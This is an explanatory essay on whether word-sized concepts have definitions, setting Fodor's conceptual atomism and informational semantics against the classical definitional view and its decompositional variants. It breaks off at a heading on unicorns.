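# Do Concepts Have Definitions? Conceptual Atomism and Decomposition in the Language of Thought

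## What the dispute is about

Conceptual atomism and the definitional view disagree about whether the word-sized concepts people think with, such as BOTTLE, TABLE and KEEP, contain simpler concepts. (Capitals mark the concept, and quotation marks the word, as in "bottle".) On the definitional view, also called the classical theory, most of them do. BOTTLE, for example, consists of simpler concepts that together give the conditions for being a bottle. Atomists hold that most word-sized concepts have no meaningful parts. They take BOTTLE to be a single symbol and think that whatever people know about bottles is stored elsewhere in the mind. The best-known atomist was the American philosopher Jerry Fodor. In *Concepts* (1998), he called the position a little lonely, since nearly everyone else in cognitive science took word-sized concepts to have structure of some kind.

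Both sides take a concept to be a mental representation, an item in the mind that stands for something and forms part of thoughts. Other philosophers take concepts to be abilities, such as the ability to tell cats from other things, or abstract objects, the meanings that the logician Gottlob Frege called senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) covers these alternatives, which are outside the dispute over atomism.

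### Why thoughts should have parts

Both positions rest on the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thinking uses inner symbols that combine by rules, as words do in sentences. William of Ockham worked out a version in the fourteenth century, and Fodor revived the idea in 1975. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, someone who believes that whales are mammals stands in a certain psychological relation to an inner sentence with that meaning. If they also have an inner sentence meaning that Moby Dick is a whale, they can derive a third from the two, meaning that Moby Dick is a mammal. The inner language is neither English nor any other spoken language, and a concept is roughly one of its words or phrases. Two people share a concept when each has an instance of the same inner symbol, much as two people can utter the same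 word.

The main reason for believing in such symbols is that people can think indefinitely many new thoughts. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, ask how many kilograms of fresh citrus go to Antarctic research stations each year. Hardly anyone has considered this question before, but everyone understands it at once. There is also no obvious longest thought, since anyone who can think about John's daughter can think about John's daughter's daughter, and so on until they run out of memory. A finite mind cannot store all these thoughts separately, but it can store a limited number of symbols and rules for combining them, and apply the rules repeatedly. This requires compositionality, the principle that the content of a complex symbol depends on the contents of its parts and how they are combined.

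Critics reply that nobody ever has infinitely many thoughts, so the unbounded capacity is an idealisation that needs no explaining. That seems a fair objection to the appeal to infinity, but the citrus question requires only that people can have new thoughts. A companion argument doesn't rely on infinity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and the natural explanation is that both thoughts use the same symbols in a different arrangement. The evidence here comes mostly from what people say, understand and notice in themselves, so it bears less directly on infants and animals.

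In these arguments, "part" means constituent. In the sentence "the dog barked and the cat fled", the words "the dog barked" form a constituent. The words "barked and the cat" also occur in the sentence, but they don't form one, because together they have no meaning. Anyone who thinks a complex thought uses all of its constituents. Pictures don't divide up in the same way. The word "red" can be removed from "a red dog", but in a picture of a red dog the same patch of paint shows both the colour and the animal. Many defenders of the language of thought hypothesis accept that minds also use images and maps. Some opponents think that neural networks, which need not contain any sentence-like symbols, could account for all thinking.

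If the arguments succeed, they show that whole thoughts have parts, and that phrasal concepts do too. WOODEN TABLE, for example, contains WOODEN and TABLE. The arguments do not settle whether lexical concepts, the ones people normally express with a single word, have parts. A limited stock of symbols can generate endless new thoughts whether TABLE is in the stock or is itself a compound of symbols in the stock. Porot and Mandelbaum remark that most early accounts of the language of thought did not specify which of its symbols were simple.

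### One symbol or several

Fodor opens his discussion of definitions with an undisputed contrast. You cannot say "brown cow" without saying "brown", but you can say "bachelor" without saying "unmarried". The dispute is about whether the same is true of mental representations, or whether the concept BACHELOR, unlike the word, contains the concept UNMARRIED.

The same goes for BOTTLE. A friend of definitions might propose this structure:

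CONTAINER + RIGID + NARROW-NECKED + FOR LIQUIDS

On that proposal, anyone who thinks that there is a bottle on the table uses CONTAINER in doing so, just as anyone who thinks about brown cows uses BROWN. The parts also determine what the concept applies to, which is whatever meets all four conditions. On the atomist's proposal, the thinker uses a single symbol in place of those parts, so something else has to connect the symbol with bottles. For Fodor, this is roughly a causal link between bottles and the symbol. Writing the concept as "BOTTLE" is neutral between the two proposals, because the capitalized word only names the representation, whether or not it has parts.

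Whether a concept is "word-sized" may depend on the language, since one language may have a word where another needs a phrase. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, accept that the category is rough but use it because it picks out the concepts people argue about. Fodor takes the problem more seriously. If a single English word expressed exactly what another language could express only by a phrase, the phrase would define the word. He thinks that most words have no definition in any language, so he has to predict that such cases are rare, and he accepts that evidence could prove him wrong.

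### Definitions, parts and structure

People often confuse three claims about a concept like BOTTLE: that it has a definition, that it has meaningful parts, and that it has inner structure of any kind. An argument for or against one of these claims often has little bearing on the others.

BOTTLE has a definition if someone could state conditions that every bottle meets and nothing else does. Such conditions specify what the concept applies to but leave open how the mind represents it. Fodor is willing to suppose that BACHELOR and UNMARRIED MAN express the same property, but he denies that one contains the other, because a mind could have both a simple and a complex symbol for a single property, just as a person can have both a name and a description. A perfect definition of "bottle" would therefore give the definitional view some support without refuting atomism. The definitional view also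 requires that the concept be made up of the concepts in its definition.

The failure of a definition doesn't show that a concept is simple, either. The four conditions above fail to define BOTTLE, since a glass vase with a thin neck seems to satisfy all of them without being a bottle, and a soft plastic squeeze bottle is not rigid. But BOTTLE could still contain CONTAINER and FOR LIQUIDS, even if nothing further would complete the list. Laurence and Margolis call this kind of structure a partial definition. They take an example from the linguist Ray Jackendoff, on whose account RED includes COLOUR. Everything red is coloured, but most coloured things are not red, so being coloured is necessary for being red but far from sufficient. Or the parts of BOTTLE might describe typical bottles, without any of them being necessary. A concept can therefore be undefinable without being simple, as Fodor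 himself insists. After arguing against definitions, he has to argue separately against every other kind of complex concept.

Inner structure is a still weaker notion. The printed word "bottle" has six letters in a fixed order, but none of them has a meaning that contributes to the meaning of the word. Similarly, an instance of an atomic concept is presumably a pattern of brain activity, which may have many physical parts. Atomists can accept this while denying that any of the parts has a meaning.

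"Structure" does not always refer to parts. Laurence and Margolis distinguish two models of conceptual structure that writers on concepts tend to leave implicit. On the containment model, a concept's structure consists of other concepts that are literally parts of it, so nobody can use the concept without using them. On the inferential model, the concept only needs to stand in a privileged relation to other concepts, usually a disposition to draw an inference. RED might then have a structure that includes COLOUR, even though a person could think of something as red without using COLOUR, provided she was disposed to infer that it was coloured. Two theorists could therefore both say that CONTAINER belongs to the structure of BOTTLE and mean quite different things. Only the containment model conflicts outright with the claim that BOTTLE has no meaningful parts. Fodor also rejects the inferential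 model, because he thinks that having a concept requires no particular inference, but this is a further claim.

### Parts of the concept and beliefs about the thing

Everyone in this debate agrees that people believe bottles hold liquids. In the language of thought, this belief is an inner sentence, BOTTLES HOLD LIQUIDS, whose constituents include the concepts BOTTLE and LIQUID. The dispute is about whether the concept BOTTLE itself has LIQUID as a constituent.

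People believe many things about bottles, such as that glass ones break, that wine comes in them, and that some shops pay for empties. Nobody wants to include all of this in the concept BOTTLE. Philosophers use the term "collateral information" for what a person knows about the things a concept applies to, beyond what makes it that concept. Defenders of definitions have to distinguish the two, so that FOR LIQUIDS is part of the concept and the price of empties is collateral information. Atomists treat everything a person believes about bottles as collateral, so they don't need this distinction, which Laurence and Margolis count among the attractions of atomism.

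Whether a belief is part of a concept or collateral to it affects who counts as having the concept. A small child may have met bottles only as things to bang on the floor and have no idea that they hold anything. If FOR LIQUIDS is part of BOTTLE, the child does not yet have that concept and is thinking about bottles with some other one. If the link with liquids is collateral, the child already has BOTTLE but doesn't know that bottles hold liquids. Fodor wants a four-year-old and an adult to share the concept HOUSE, partly because a generalisation such as "thirsty people seek water" covers many people only if they all have the concept WATER. A defender of definitions can also allow child and adult to share a concept, by supposing that they have the same short definition and differ in their other beliefs.

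Even if it is necessarily true, and not just widely believed, that every bottle is a container, it doesn't follow that CONTAINER is part of BOTTLE. Fodor makes a parallel point about the verb "keep". Keeping something may well be a kind of causing, but KEEP could still be a simple symbol without CAUSE inside it. He also points out that the number 2 is necessarily prime, though people presumably had the concept of 2 for thousands of years before anyone had the concept of a prime. A necessary truth about things shows that one concept is part of another only with a further premise, for instance that the part is the best explanation of how people reason.

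Some of this could become a quarrel about labels. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in their *Review of Jerry A. Fodor's Concepts Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong*, suggest that a concept may have an atomic core, which fixes what the concept applies to, together with a body of information about typical cases. An atomist could accept all of that and merely decline to call the information part of the concept. The more substantive question is whether people can think about bottles as bottles without using CONTAINER. They can't if BOTTLE contains CONTAINER, but they can if the two are only associated, even if they seldom do. The difference is hard to test because a strong enough association would look very much like containment to an observer.

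### How many primitives

Both sides need primitive concepts, meaning concepts with no meaningful parts. If BOTTLE contains CONTAINER, then CONTAINER may have parts too, and so may those parts, but decomposition has to end somewhere because definitions use concepts, and not all of those can have definitions of their own.

The disagreement is over how many primitive concepts there are and which ones. Atomists think there are nearly as many as there are word-sized concepts, which for an adult means many thousands. Linguists who analyse word meanings into elements generally expect far fewer primitives than the words they hope to analyse. Fodor reports, with some amusement, that almost everybody counts RED as primitive, more liberal theorists add CAUSE or AGENT, and there is a strong consensus against DOORKNOB and CARBURETTOR. He could find no rules behind these choices. Empiricist philosophers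 tried to identify the primitives by their place in the theory of knowledge, but by Fodor's account they failed.

People argue heatedly about whether DOORKNOB is a primitive concept because a person can apparently learn a complex concept by putting its parts together, but can't learn a primitive one that way. If many concepts are primitive, then many may be unlearned.

Each view is also a claim about most lexical concepts, not all of them. Fodor is willing to grant that BACHELOR has a definition, and that sixty or seventy other concepts do too, since the *Oxford English Dictionary* has about half a million words. His opponents already accept that a few lexical concepts are simple. BACHELOR, the stock example in this literature for decades, therefore does very little to settle the dispute.

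## The case for definitions

BACHELOR may do little to settle the dispute, but it shows why definitions appealed to people for so long. Parts of the definitional view go back to antiquity, and Laurence and Margolis date the first serious challenges to the 1950s in philosophy and the 1970s in psychology. The view's great advantage is that a single structure explains how people learn a concept, how they apply it, and what it refers to.

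Suppose that BACHELOR consists of UNMARRIED and MAN. A child who already has those two concepts can learn BACHELOR by combining them. She can then decide whether her uncle is a bachelor by checking whether he is a man and whether he is unmarried, which roughly reverses the process of learning. The same two parts also determine that the concept refers to everyone who meets both conditions, whatever the child believes about them. If her uncle has secretly married, she will judge that he is a bachelor and be wrong, because he fails a condition in her own concept. Any theory of concepts has to allow for such mistakes, and the definitional view does so without further assumptions.

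The linguist Eve Clark worked out the learning story in more detail for "brother" in 1973. On her account, a child starts with little more than MALE and NOT ADULT, so "brother" means about the same as "boy". Later the child drops NOT ADULT, adds SIBLING, and finally adds that the relation is reciprocal. At the first stage, children should be willing to call any boy a brother but reluctant to call a grown man one.

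A theory that explains learning, sorting and reference separately also has to explain why the features people check for tend to pick out the things the concept refers to. The definitional view doesn't need this extra explanation, because it uses one set of conditions for all three. Those conditions would also explain why "he is a bachelor" seems to guarantee "he is unmarried". But if BOTTLE has no definition, the view loses its account of how people learn the concept, how they sort things under it and what it refers to.

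### A large vocabulary from a small base

Definitions could also let a person build many concepts from few elements. Two yes-or-no features, MALE and ADULT, divide human beings into four groups, which correspond to "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl". Adding MARRIED makes eight combinations, and each further feature doubles the number, so 20 features distinguish 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations, more than the number of words in the *Oxford English Dictionary*. A few dozen features might therefore be enough to build a very large stock of concepts, and only those features would have to be acquired in some other way.

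These figures are upper limits, because many combinations of features, such as a married boy, have no single English word. A more serious worry is that telling a million things apart is much easier than defining them. A librarian could label each of a million books with its own string of 20 ones and zeros, but nobody could learn anything about a book from its string. So the arithmetic shows that a small set of features could be enough to tell words apart, but it gives no reason to think that any particular 20 features define them.

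Fodor, who had not yet turned against definitions, and the philosopher Jerrold Katz made an early attempt to say what the features are. *The Structure of a Semantic Theory* (Katz and Fodor, 1963) gives "bachelor" a branching entry with four senses, including a young knight who serves under another knight's banner and a young fur seal without a mate in the breeding season. The branch for the familiar sense runs through HUMAN and MALE to a final item, WHO HAS NEVER MARRIED. Replacing MALE with FEMALE gives "spinster". The same swap relates "uncle" to "aunt" and "bull" to "cow", so one pair of features captures a relation found throughout the vocabulary.

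The final item, unlike the others, is what Katz and Fodor called a distinguisher. It covers whatever is peculiar to the meaning of a single word, and they offered no general account of these peculiarities. This puts the economy in some doubt. If most words need their own distinguisher, and nobody can break distinguishers down further, then there are about as many basic elements as words.

Katz went on developing the system without Fodor. Katz (1982), in *Common Sense in Semantics*, adds general rules, for example that whatever has the feature ARTIFACT also has OBJECT and PHYSICAL, so the entries for "chair", "table", "truck" and "bus" don't have to list those two features. The rules also show that features are not independent. Under this example rule, ARTIFACT, OBJECT and PHYSICAL allow only five combinations, where three independent features would allow eight.

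Dictionaries provide a rough check on how small the base could be, since they define words by means of other words. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014) treats the dictionary as a network of defining and defined words, and looks for the smallest set from which a reader could reach all the others through definitions alone. That set is about 1% of the dictionary. A companion study, *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (Picard, Lord and colleagues, 2013), describes such sets as about half the size of a kernel that makes up 10% of the dictionary, which would be nearer 5%. Either figure is encouraging for defenders of definitions. But few dictionary entries state exact conditions. They are hints for readers who already know a good deal, so a reader who can work out what a word means from its entry may be relying on much more than the entry.

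### Sensory and abstract primitives

The oldest view of the base, called empiricism, is that it comes from experience. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, took the idea of the sun to combine BRIGHT, HOT, ROUNDISH and HAVING A REGULAR MOTION, perhaps with some others. He thought the mind forms even the most abstruse ideas by repeating and joining ideas it got from the senses or from noticing its own operations. David Hume, in the eighteenth century, also treated ideas as the elements of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that early writers like these often took ideas to be mental images.

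Sensory primitives are appealing because their link with the world seems easy to understand, since yellow things cause sensations of yellow. It is harder to build ordinary concepts out of sensations. Locke tried to analyze LIE into articulate sounds, ideas in the speaker's mind, words as the signs of those ideas, and an affirmation or negation that puts the signs together differently from the ideas. He stopped there, saying that going further would bore his readers. But as several critics have observed, SPEAKER and AFFIRMATION seem no closer to the senses than LIE, so it is unclear that he made any progress. Appealing to mental images doesn't help either because, as Katz points out, "nevertheless" and "infinity" are meaningful but call up no picture.

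Linguists who decompose word meanings have mostly dropped the sensory requirement. Katz's features for "chair" include ARTIFACT and FURNITURE, and he analyses "chase" as fast physical movement towards something's location in order to catch it. Clark allowed that some features might be irreducibly social or cultural. Jackendoff's primitives are very general categories, such as EVENT, STATE, PLACE and THING, along with principles for combining them. He holds that nobody can justify a primitive in isolation, and that we should accept a set of primitives because together they capture generalisations about language.

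Definitions in this tradition can also be more than lists of features. The philosopher David Pitt defines "polygon" as "closed rectilinear plane figure". *In defense of definitions* (Pitt, 1999) observes that a polygon is a kind of plane figure but not a kind of rectilinear thing, so the parts of the definition play different roles. A list of features would leave out this difference.

Some researchers still look for primitives in experience. Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation*, propose about 65 experiential attributes and object that the yes-or-no features of the classical theories are themselves complex concepts. That objection seems fair for a feature like FURNITURE, but it's less clear how experiential attributes would represent the meaning of "nevertheless".

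### Fathers and male parents

Pitt also argues for definitions from judgments that English speakers make. They recognise that "father" and "male parent" mean the same, that "male father" is redundant, and that "male" and "female" are opposites. If the meaning of "father" consists of the meanings of "male" and "parent", the first two facts follow, because "father" and "male parent" have the same parts and adding "male" to "father" adds nothing. "Male" and "female" are opposites, on this account, because their meanings contain incompatible elements. Pitt argues that atomists have to accept each of these as a brute fact about the language. He grants that every theory will have some brute facts, but thinks that the better theory has fewer of them.

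Katz had made a related point by imagining the simplest possible theory of meaning, which assigns a number to each sense. Two expressions are synonymous if they have the same number, and an expression is ambiguous if it has more than one. The theory handles these properties well, but it can't explain why a cottage is a kind of dwelling, because nothing about one number makes it part of another. Katz concludes that a theory of meaning needs something like the diagrams chemists use to show the structure of molecules, because numbering senses is like only naming the molecules.

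His own example of a redundant phrase is "naked nude", in contrast to "naked nudist". He defines a redundant phrase as one that means the same as its main word, so someone who represented meanings only as numbers could record the redundancy by giving "naked nude" and "nude" the same number. That would not explain why "naked" adds nothing to the meaning of "nude" but does add something to the meaning of "nudist".

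Atomists can explain a little more of this than Pitt suggests. They can say that FATHER and MALE PARENT express the same property, and that "male father" sounds redundant because everyone knows that fathers are male. But everyone also knows that fathers are mortal, and "mortal father" doesn't seem redundant in the same way. If speakers reliably hear this difference, the view that FATHER contains MALE explains it better than common knowledge does.

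Showing that word meanings have parts does not show that concepts do. By 1982 Katz had come to think of meanings as abstract objects, as many philosophers think of numbers, rather than as anything psychological, and he compared linguistics to mathematics. A person could accept that the meaning of "father" contains that of "male" and still hold, with Fodor, that people think about fathers using one simple symbol. The examples also favour the argument, because kinship terms are among the easiest words to define. Few speakers have an equally firm sense of which phrase means the same as "bottle" or "keep". The argument therefore has much less support for most words, as later attempts at definition bear out.

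### What the primitives refer to

The definitional account of reference is incomplete. If BACHELOR refers to whatever is both unmarried and a man, we still need to explain what makes UNMARRIED and MAN refer to the things they do. In *Against definitions*, Fodor, Garrett and colleagues (1980) used this gap to argue against the whole approach.

They start by pointing out that a definition fixes what "bachelor" applies to only relative to what "unmarried man" applies to. Defining "unmarried man" in turn, perhaps as "adult human male without a spouse", raises the same question about another set of words. The chain ends in primitives, which must get their reference in an entirely different way. Until a theorist explains how, they say, he has only "a theory of a relation between uninterpreted linguistic forms". Someone who tries to learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language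 faces the same problem. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* calls it the symbol grounding problem, and it is why the defining 1% of words matters, since a reader must learn at least those in some way other than by looking them up.

In the empiricist explanation, the primitives express sensory and motor properties, and the senses connect them causally with the world. But Fodor and colleagues found no convincing definition of an ordinary non-sensory word in sensory vocabulary. They concluded that definitions may well play no part in explaining how language relates to the world.

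Pitt replies that "fixing" a word's reference can mean assigning it or constraining it. To assign reference is to connect a word with something in the world. To constrain it is to limit what the word could refer to, given the reference of other words. Definitions constrain reference, whether or not anyone has explained how reference is assigned. If someone tells you that "blick" means "red dax", you know that every blick is a dax, and that if there are no daxes there are no blicks, even if you have no idea what a dax is.

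He adds that the problem is at least as bad for atomists. If nearly every word is primitive, atomists must explain how many thousands of words attach directly to the world, while their opponents hope to explain far fewer. Any solution atomists find would also work for their opponents' primitives. Fodor and colleagues themselves thought the best hope was a causal link between words and things that need not run wholly through the senses, and that proposal does not require words to lack definitions.

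Pitt seems right that the 1980 argument does not refute the definitional view. But the unified account used definitions to explain what concepts refer to, and in his reply they only constrain reference, which is part of that explanation. BACHELOR gets its reference from its parts, but something else must connect those parts to the world. An atomist can then ask why the same kind of link could not connect BACHELOR to the world directly.

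Definitions reduce the number of primitive concepts, which helps if each primitive needs its own explanation of how it connects to the world. How much they help also depends on which concepts are primitive. Sensory primitives would be fairly easy to connect to the world, but hardly anyone can define ordinary words in terms of them. The abstract primitives that linguists propose make for better definitions, but it is hard to see why a causal link between ARTIFACT and artifacts would be easier to explain than one between BOTTLE and bottles.

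## The case for concepts without parts

Atomists accept that comparison and give BOTTLE its own causal link to the world. In Fodor's version, having one concept never requires having any other, so a person could have DOG without ANIMAL, or BACHELOR without UNMARRIED. He qualifies this with "well, hardly ever", because there are exceptions. Nobody can have BROWN COW without BROWN, and Weiskopf notes in *Atomism, Pluralism, and Conceptual Content* that even atomists tend to explain logical concepts, such as AND, by the inferences people draw with them.

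Fodor's position, informational atomism, combines two theses that Horsey (2006) states separately in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*. One is conceptual atomism, and the other is informational semantics, the thesis that lawful relations between mind and world entirely determine what a concept means. Fodor wants both because an inference involves more than one concept, so if a concept's meaning depended even partly on inferences, nobody could have one concept without having others. But atomism doesn't require his account of meaning, and some atomists reject it.

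### Meaning as a lawful link

"Information" here means reliable correlation, as when a tree's rings carry information about its age. Fodor applies the idea to symbols in the mind. He supposes it is a law that dogs cause people to token DOG in suitable circumstances. A tokening is one occurrence of the symbol in someone's thinking. On his view, DOG means dog because of this law. The law connects the property of being a dog with the property of causing DOG tokenings, so it covers possible cases as well as actual ones. Someone who has never met a dog can therefore have the concept, provided that dogs would have the right effect on her.

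On the rival view, a concept gets at least part of its meaning from the inferences people draw with it. Defenders of this view often compare concepts to chess pieces. Just as a rook is what it is through its relations to the other pieces, DOG is what it is partly through its relation to ANIMAL. Fodor replies that chess pieces don't mean anything, so a queen can't be translated the way "dog" can be translated into French as "chien".

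Fodor also worries that explaining meaning by inference is circular. He explains thinking as computation, a causal process that operates on symbols and respects their meanings. If those meanings depended on inferences, meaning and inference would each explain the other. A defender of inferential roles could avoid the circle by explaining computation without mentioning meaning, but Fodor thinks every attempt he has seen counts all causal processes as computations.

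Keil and Wilson doubt that his view is right even about RED, which ought to be one of its easiest cases. In *The Concept Concept* (Keil and Wilson, 2000), they say they might hesitate to credit RED to an organism that could see only red things and could not think about any other colour. That intuition has some pull, but an atomist might reach the same verdict for a different reason. Everything such an organism can see is red, so it is hard to say whether its symbol tracks being red or being visible.

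### How a thought can be mistaken

As it stands, the account does not allow for mistaken thoughts. Suppose a woman sees a fox across a dark field and thinks that it is a dog. The fox has caused her to token DOG, and a fox in that light and at that distance would do so again. So it is a law that dogs cause DOG, and also a law that foxes on dark nights do. If lawful causes fix meaning, DOG should mean "dog or fox on a dark night", and her thought would have been true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

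Fodor's solution is to ask what would happen to each link without the other. If dogs stopped causing people to token DOG, foxes would stop too, because they cause DOG only when people take them for dogs. If the fox link were removed instead, perhaps by giving everyone excellent night vision, dogs would still cause DOG. The fox link therefore depends on the dog link but not vice versa, which Fodor calls asymmetric dependence. He proposes that a concept means the property whose link all the others depend on, so DOG means dog and the woman was wrong.

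The same test deals with causes that involve no mistake. The question "What kind of animal is called Fido?" makes people think of dogs, and the thought of a lead hanging by the door may do the same. The test correctly excludes both from the meaning of DOG, since the question would not bring DOG to mind unless dogs did. Margolis (1998), in *How to Acquire a Concept*, prefers Fodor's solution to its competitors because it treats error as one case of a more general fact, that a symbol keeps its meaning whatever causes it.

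The dependence also has to hold at a single time, regardless of how the links formed. Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a bell only because they already salivated at food, but salivating does not mean food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives this case as the reason for the condition. The condition would require that breaking the food link today also break the bell link today, but a trained dog would presumably go on salivating at the bell for a while.

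On the other main approach, meaning depends heavily on history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* counts the American philosopher Ruth Millikan as an atomist too, but she explains meaning by biological function. Suppose some rabbits inherit neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. These rabbits survive more often and pass the neurons on, so the neurons come to have the function of registering dogs. When a bush sets them off, they have misfired.

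Fodor objects that the same history would give the rabbits' neurons the function of registering things that look like dogs. Millikan answers that dogs eat rabbits and look-alikes don't, so only avoiding dogs explains why the rabbits survived. But by the same reasoning, the neurons' function might be to register predators of a certain sort, whether or not they are dogs. Millikan still agrees with Fodor that a concept's relation to the world, rather than its relation to other concepts, settles what it refers to.

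### Names, elms and descriptions

Atomists took some of their best examples from the philosophy of language. Many philosophers once thought that a name stands for whatever fits a description in the speaker's mind. The philosopher Saul Kripke attacked this view in the 1970s with a story about the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Most people who have heard of Gödel know nothing else about him, so if their concept of him is a description, it must be something like "the discoverer of the incompleteness of arithmetic".

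Suppose another man discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic, and Gödel killed him and published the work as his own. On the description view, people who say "Gödel discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic" are talking about the dead man, so what they say is true. Kripke thought they were obviously saying something false about Gödel. He concluded that a name is a tag that refers to a person through a causal connection to that person.

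Another American philosopher, Hilary Putnam, made a similar point about words for kinds of things. He admitted he could not tell an elm from a beech. His description of one would presumably fit the other, but his word "elm" still referred to elms. Atomists extend the lesson to concepts in general. In their view, DOG and ELM are also tags that refer to dogs and elms, whatever the thinker believes about them.

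A 2004 study by Edouard Machery and colleagues questioned whether everyone shares Kripke's judgment about Gödel. Even if everyone does, the examples show only that a person can be wrong about the best-known facts about a thing and still think about it, not that a person could be wrong about everything. Nobody imagines finding out that Gödel was a number, so PERSON might still be part of the concept, and Putnam did at least know that elms were trees. The examples are therefore good evidence against identifying a concept with a full description, but weaker evidence against partial definitions.

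### Sharing a concept with Aristotle

Fodor believes that he shared the concept FOOD with Aristotle, TRIANGLE with Einstein, and TREE with Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child. These people had very different beliefs. If a person's beliefs determined which concepts she had, hardly any two people would share a concept, and the generalisation about thirsty people would cover almost nobody. If only the link with the world matters, Fodor and Keller can share TREE, since trees affected them both, though by different routes.

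The usual reply is that people's concepts need only be similar. Fodor thinks this reply assumes the shared concepts it tries to avoid. Suppose two people agree that George Washington was the first American president and that he cut down a cherry tree, but disagree about whether he had false teeth. Their concepts of Washington seem similar because they share most of their beliefs about him. But if they share those beliefs, they also share the concepts in them, such as PRESIDENT and TREE, and don't just have similar ones. If their beliefs are only similar, we must still explain what makes them similar, and the same question comes up again.

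Assigning probabilities to the beliefs doesn't help. One person might be almost certain that Millard Fillmore was president while another gives it a probability of 0.07, but they disagree only if both are judging the same proposition.

Fodor seems right that similarity requires some identity, though it may not require much. If everyone shared a small stock of primitive concepts, theorists could measure how similar any two other concepts were by counting the primitives they had in common. So the argument is strongest against holism, the view that a concept's identity depends on its place among all of a person's beliefs. It is weaker against short definitions, which people with different beliefs can share. Holism was the target Fodor cared about most. In a passage that Jacob (2020) quotes, Fodor says that he hates relativism and regards holism as the main argument for it.

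### What people know about bottles

Atomists accept that people have stereotypes and that beliefs about bottles matter to people's thinking, though critics sometimes take them to deny this. They deny only that the stereotypes and beliefs are part of the concept. As Weiskopf puts it in *The Origins of Concepts*, they allow a concept to come with an "arbitrarily large database of information".

Margolis compares the mind to a filing system. Each concept is a labelled file, and its entries are what the person knows or believes. The file on cats might record that they have fur, that they purr, and that the neighbour has three. Most theorists of concepts think that the entries determine the label, so a file is about cats because it contains the right information about them. On Fodor's theory, the file gets its label from its connection with cats in the world outside the filing system.

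A file can also contain a stereotype. People judge that apples are more typical fruit than plums, and they are quicker to say that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is. An atomist can explain this by what is in the file on fruit and how people search it. Such results are evidence about the information people use to sort things, but they don't settle whether that information is part of the concept. Atomists exclude stereotypes from concepts largely because stereotypes do not combine as the parts of thoughts must, as Salo (2002) argues in *Lexical Atomism and the Principle of (Psycho)semantic Compositionality*.

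### What keeps the link in place

The entries in the file also help to connect the concept with the world. There is no basic law of nature that protons cause PROTON, so something has to carry the effect from the proton to the thought. Margolis calls this a sustaining mechanism. For a physicist, the mechanism is mostly theoretical knowledge, which lets her infer from the results of an experiment that a proton is present.

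Most people have no such theory, but they can rely on someone who does. To have the concept ELM, Putnam needed only superficial information, such as that people call these trees "elms", and a willingness to defer to botanists. Fodor sees little difference between asking a botanist about a tree and dipping litmus paper into a liquid. In both cases, a person arranges for the world to cause her to have a true belief.

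People can usually identify cats without experts. They know what Margolis calls the cat syndrome, a collection of easily noticed signs such as the animal's shape, gait and sounds. They also assume that some hidden property makes a thing a cat and causes these signs. A skunk made up to look like a cat would show many of the same signs and would therefore cause CAT, but because of this assumption, someone who found out about the make-up would stop thinking of the skunk as a cat. Her readiness to take back the thought makes the link between fake cats and CAT depend on the link between cats and CAT, as Fodor's theory requires.

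Fodor's list of the mechanisms that can link thoughts to dogs is deliberately open-ended. A bell that rings when a dog shakes its head can make the owner think of the dog, and so can gossip, radar, or tooth marks on bones that archaeologists dug up in Sumer. Having the concept DOG consists in having a reliable link with dogs, whichever mechanism maintains it.

This makes the original claim less dramatic than it sounded. If only physical theory or trust in physicists can connect a person with protons, then anyone who has PROTON must have many other concepts as well. Fodor can still say that she doesn't need any particular one of them, because another route would have worked, and this still conflicts with the definitional view.

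Keil and Wilson suggest that the partial understanding people use to pick out a kind may be part of their concept of it. An atomist will answer that people can replace one such understanding with another and still think about the same things. But this answer works only if thinking about the same things is enough for having the same concept.

### Water and H2O

That is a problem because being water and being H2O are the same property. Whatever is lawfully linked with one is lawfully linked with the other, so on Fodor's theory WATER and H2O mean the same. Yet people thought about water for thousands of years before anyone thought about hydrogen. Times Higher Education's *Lessons in Mentalese* (1998), a review of Fodor's book, gives a more elaborate example. Lois Lane believes that Superman adores groundhogs and that Clark Kent loathes woodchucks. She is rational, even though Superman is Clark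 Kent and groundhogs are woodchucks.

Fodor accepts that WATER and H2O have the same content but denies that they are the same concept. He takes a concept to be a content together with what Frege called a mode of presentation, a way of thinking about what the concept refers to. Fodor identifies modes of presentation with symbols in the head, rather than with abstract meanings as Frege did. H2O is a complex symbol that includes HYDROGEN, while WATER is a simple one.

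Two simple symbols can also stand for one thing. Suppose all you know about Jackson and Pollock is that Jackson was a painter and Pollock was a painter. You can still sensibly wonder whether Jackson was Pollock. Since you have the same information about both, the two concepts seem to differ in your mind only in being different symbols.

Fodor also argues that abstract meanings could not do this job. A thinker can use one diagram of a triangle to think about triangles, equilateral triangles, or closed figures in general. If abstract meanings are like diagrams, a person might grasp one meaning in several ways, and then we could not tell from the meaning which way she was thinking.

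Stainton and Viger (2000) defend Frege with the example of Juan, who thinks in both Spanish and English. Juan is a little readier to conclude that Latin philosophers were gifted when he thinks of "Cicerón" than when he thinks of "Cicero". The two names have the same meaning for him, and Frege would have attributed the difference to tone. So Frege never needed each meaning to go with exactly one way of thinking. This seems a fair defence of Frege, but Stainton and Viger allow that they may be conceding what matters most to Fodor, that something in the head distinguishes concepts of the same thing.

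The solution works better within one mind than between two. Lois simply has two symbols, but it is harder to say what makes her symbol for water the same as Aristotle's. Fodor suggests that modes of presentation differ in the mental processes they cause. If so, a symbol's effects on thinking help to decide which concept it is, and those effects depend partly on the thinker's other beliefs. Aristotle believed very different things about water, so it is no longer clear that he and Lois had the same concept, as the argument from shared concepts was supposed to ensure.

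An atomist could say that people need to share only the content of a concept, not its mode of presentation. Shared content is enough to explain why thirsty people seek water, but not why Lois treats Superman and Clark Kent so differently. Mölder (1999), in *Informational Atomism versus Inferential Role Semantics in Jerry Fodor's Concepts*, similarly complains that Fodor leaves out the cognitive significance of concepts.

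### Unicorns

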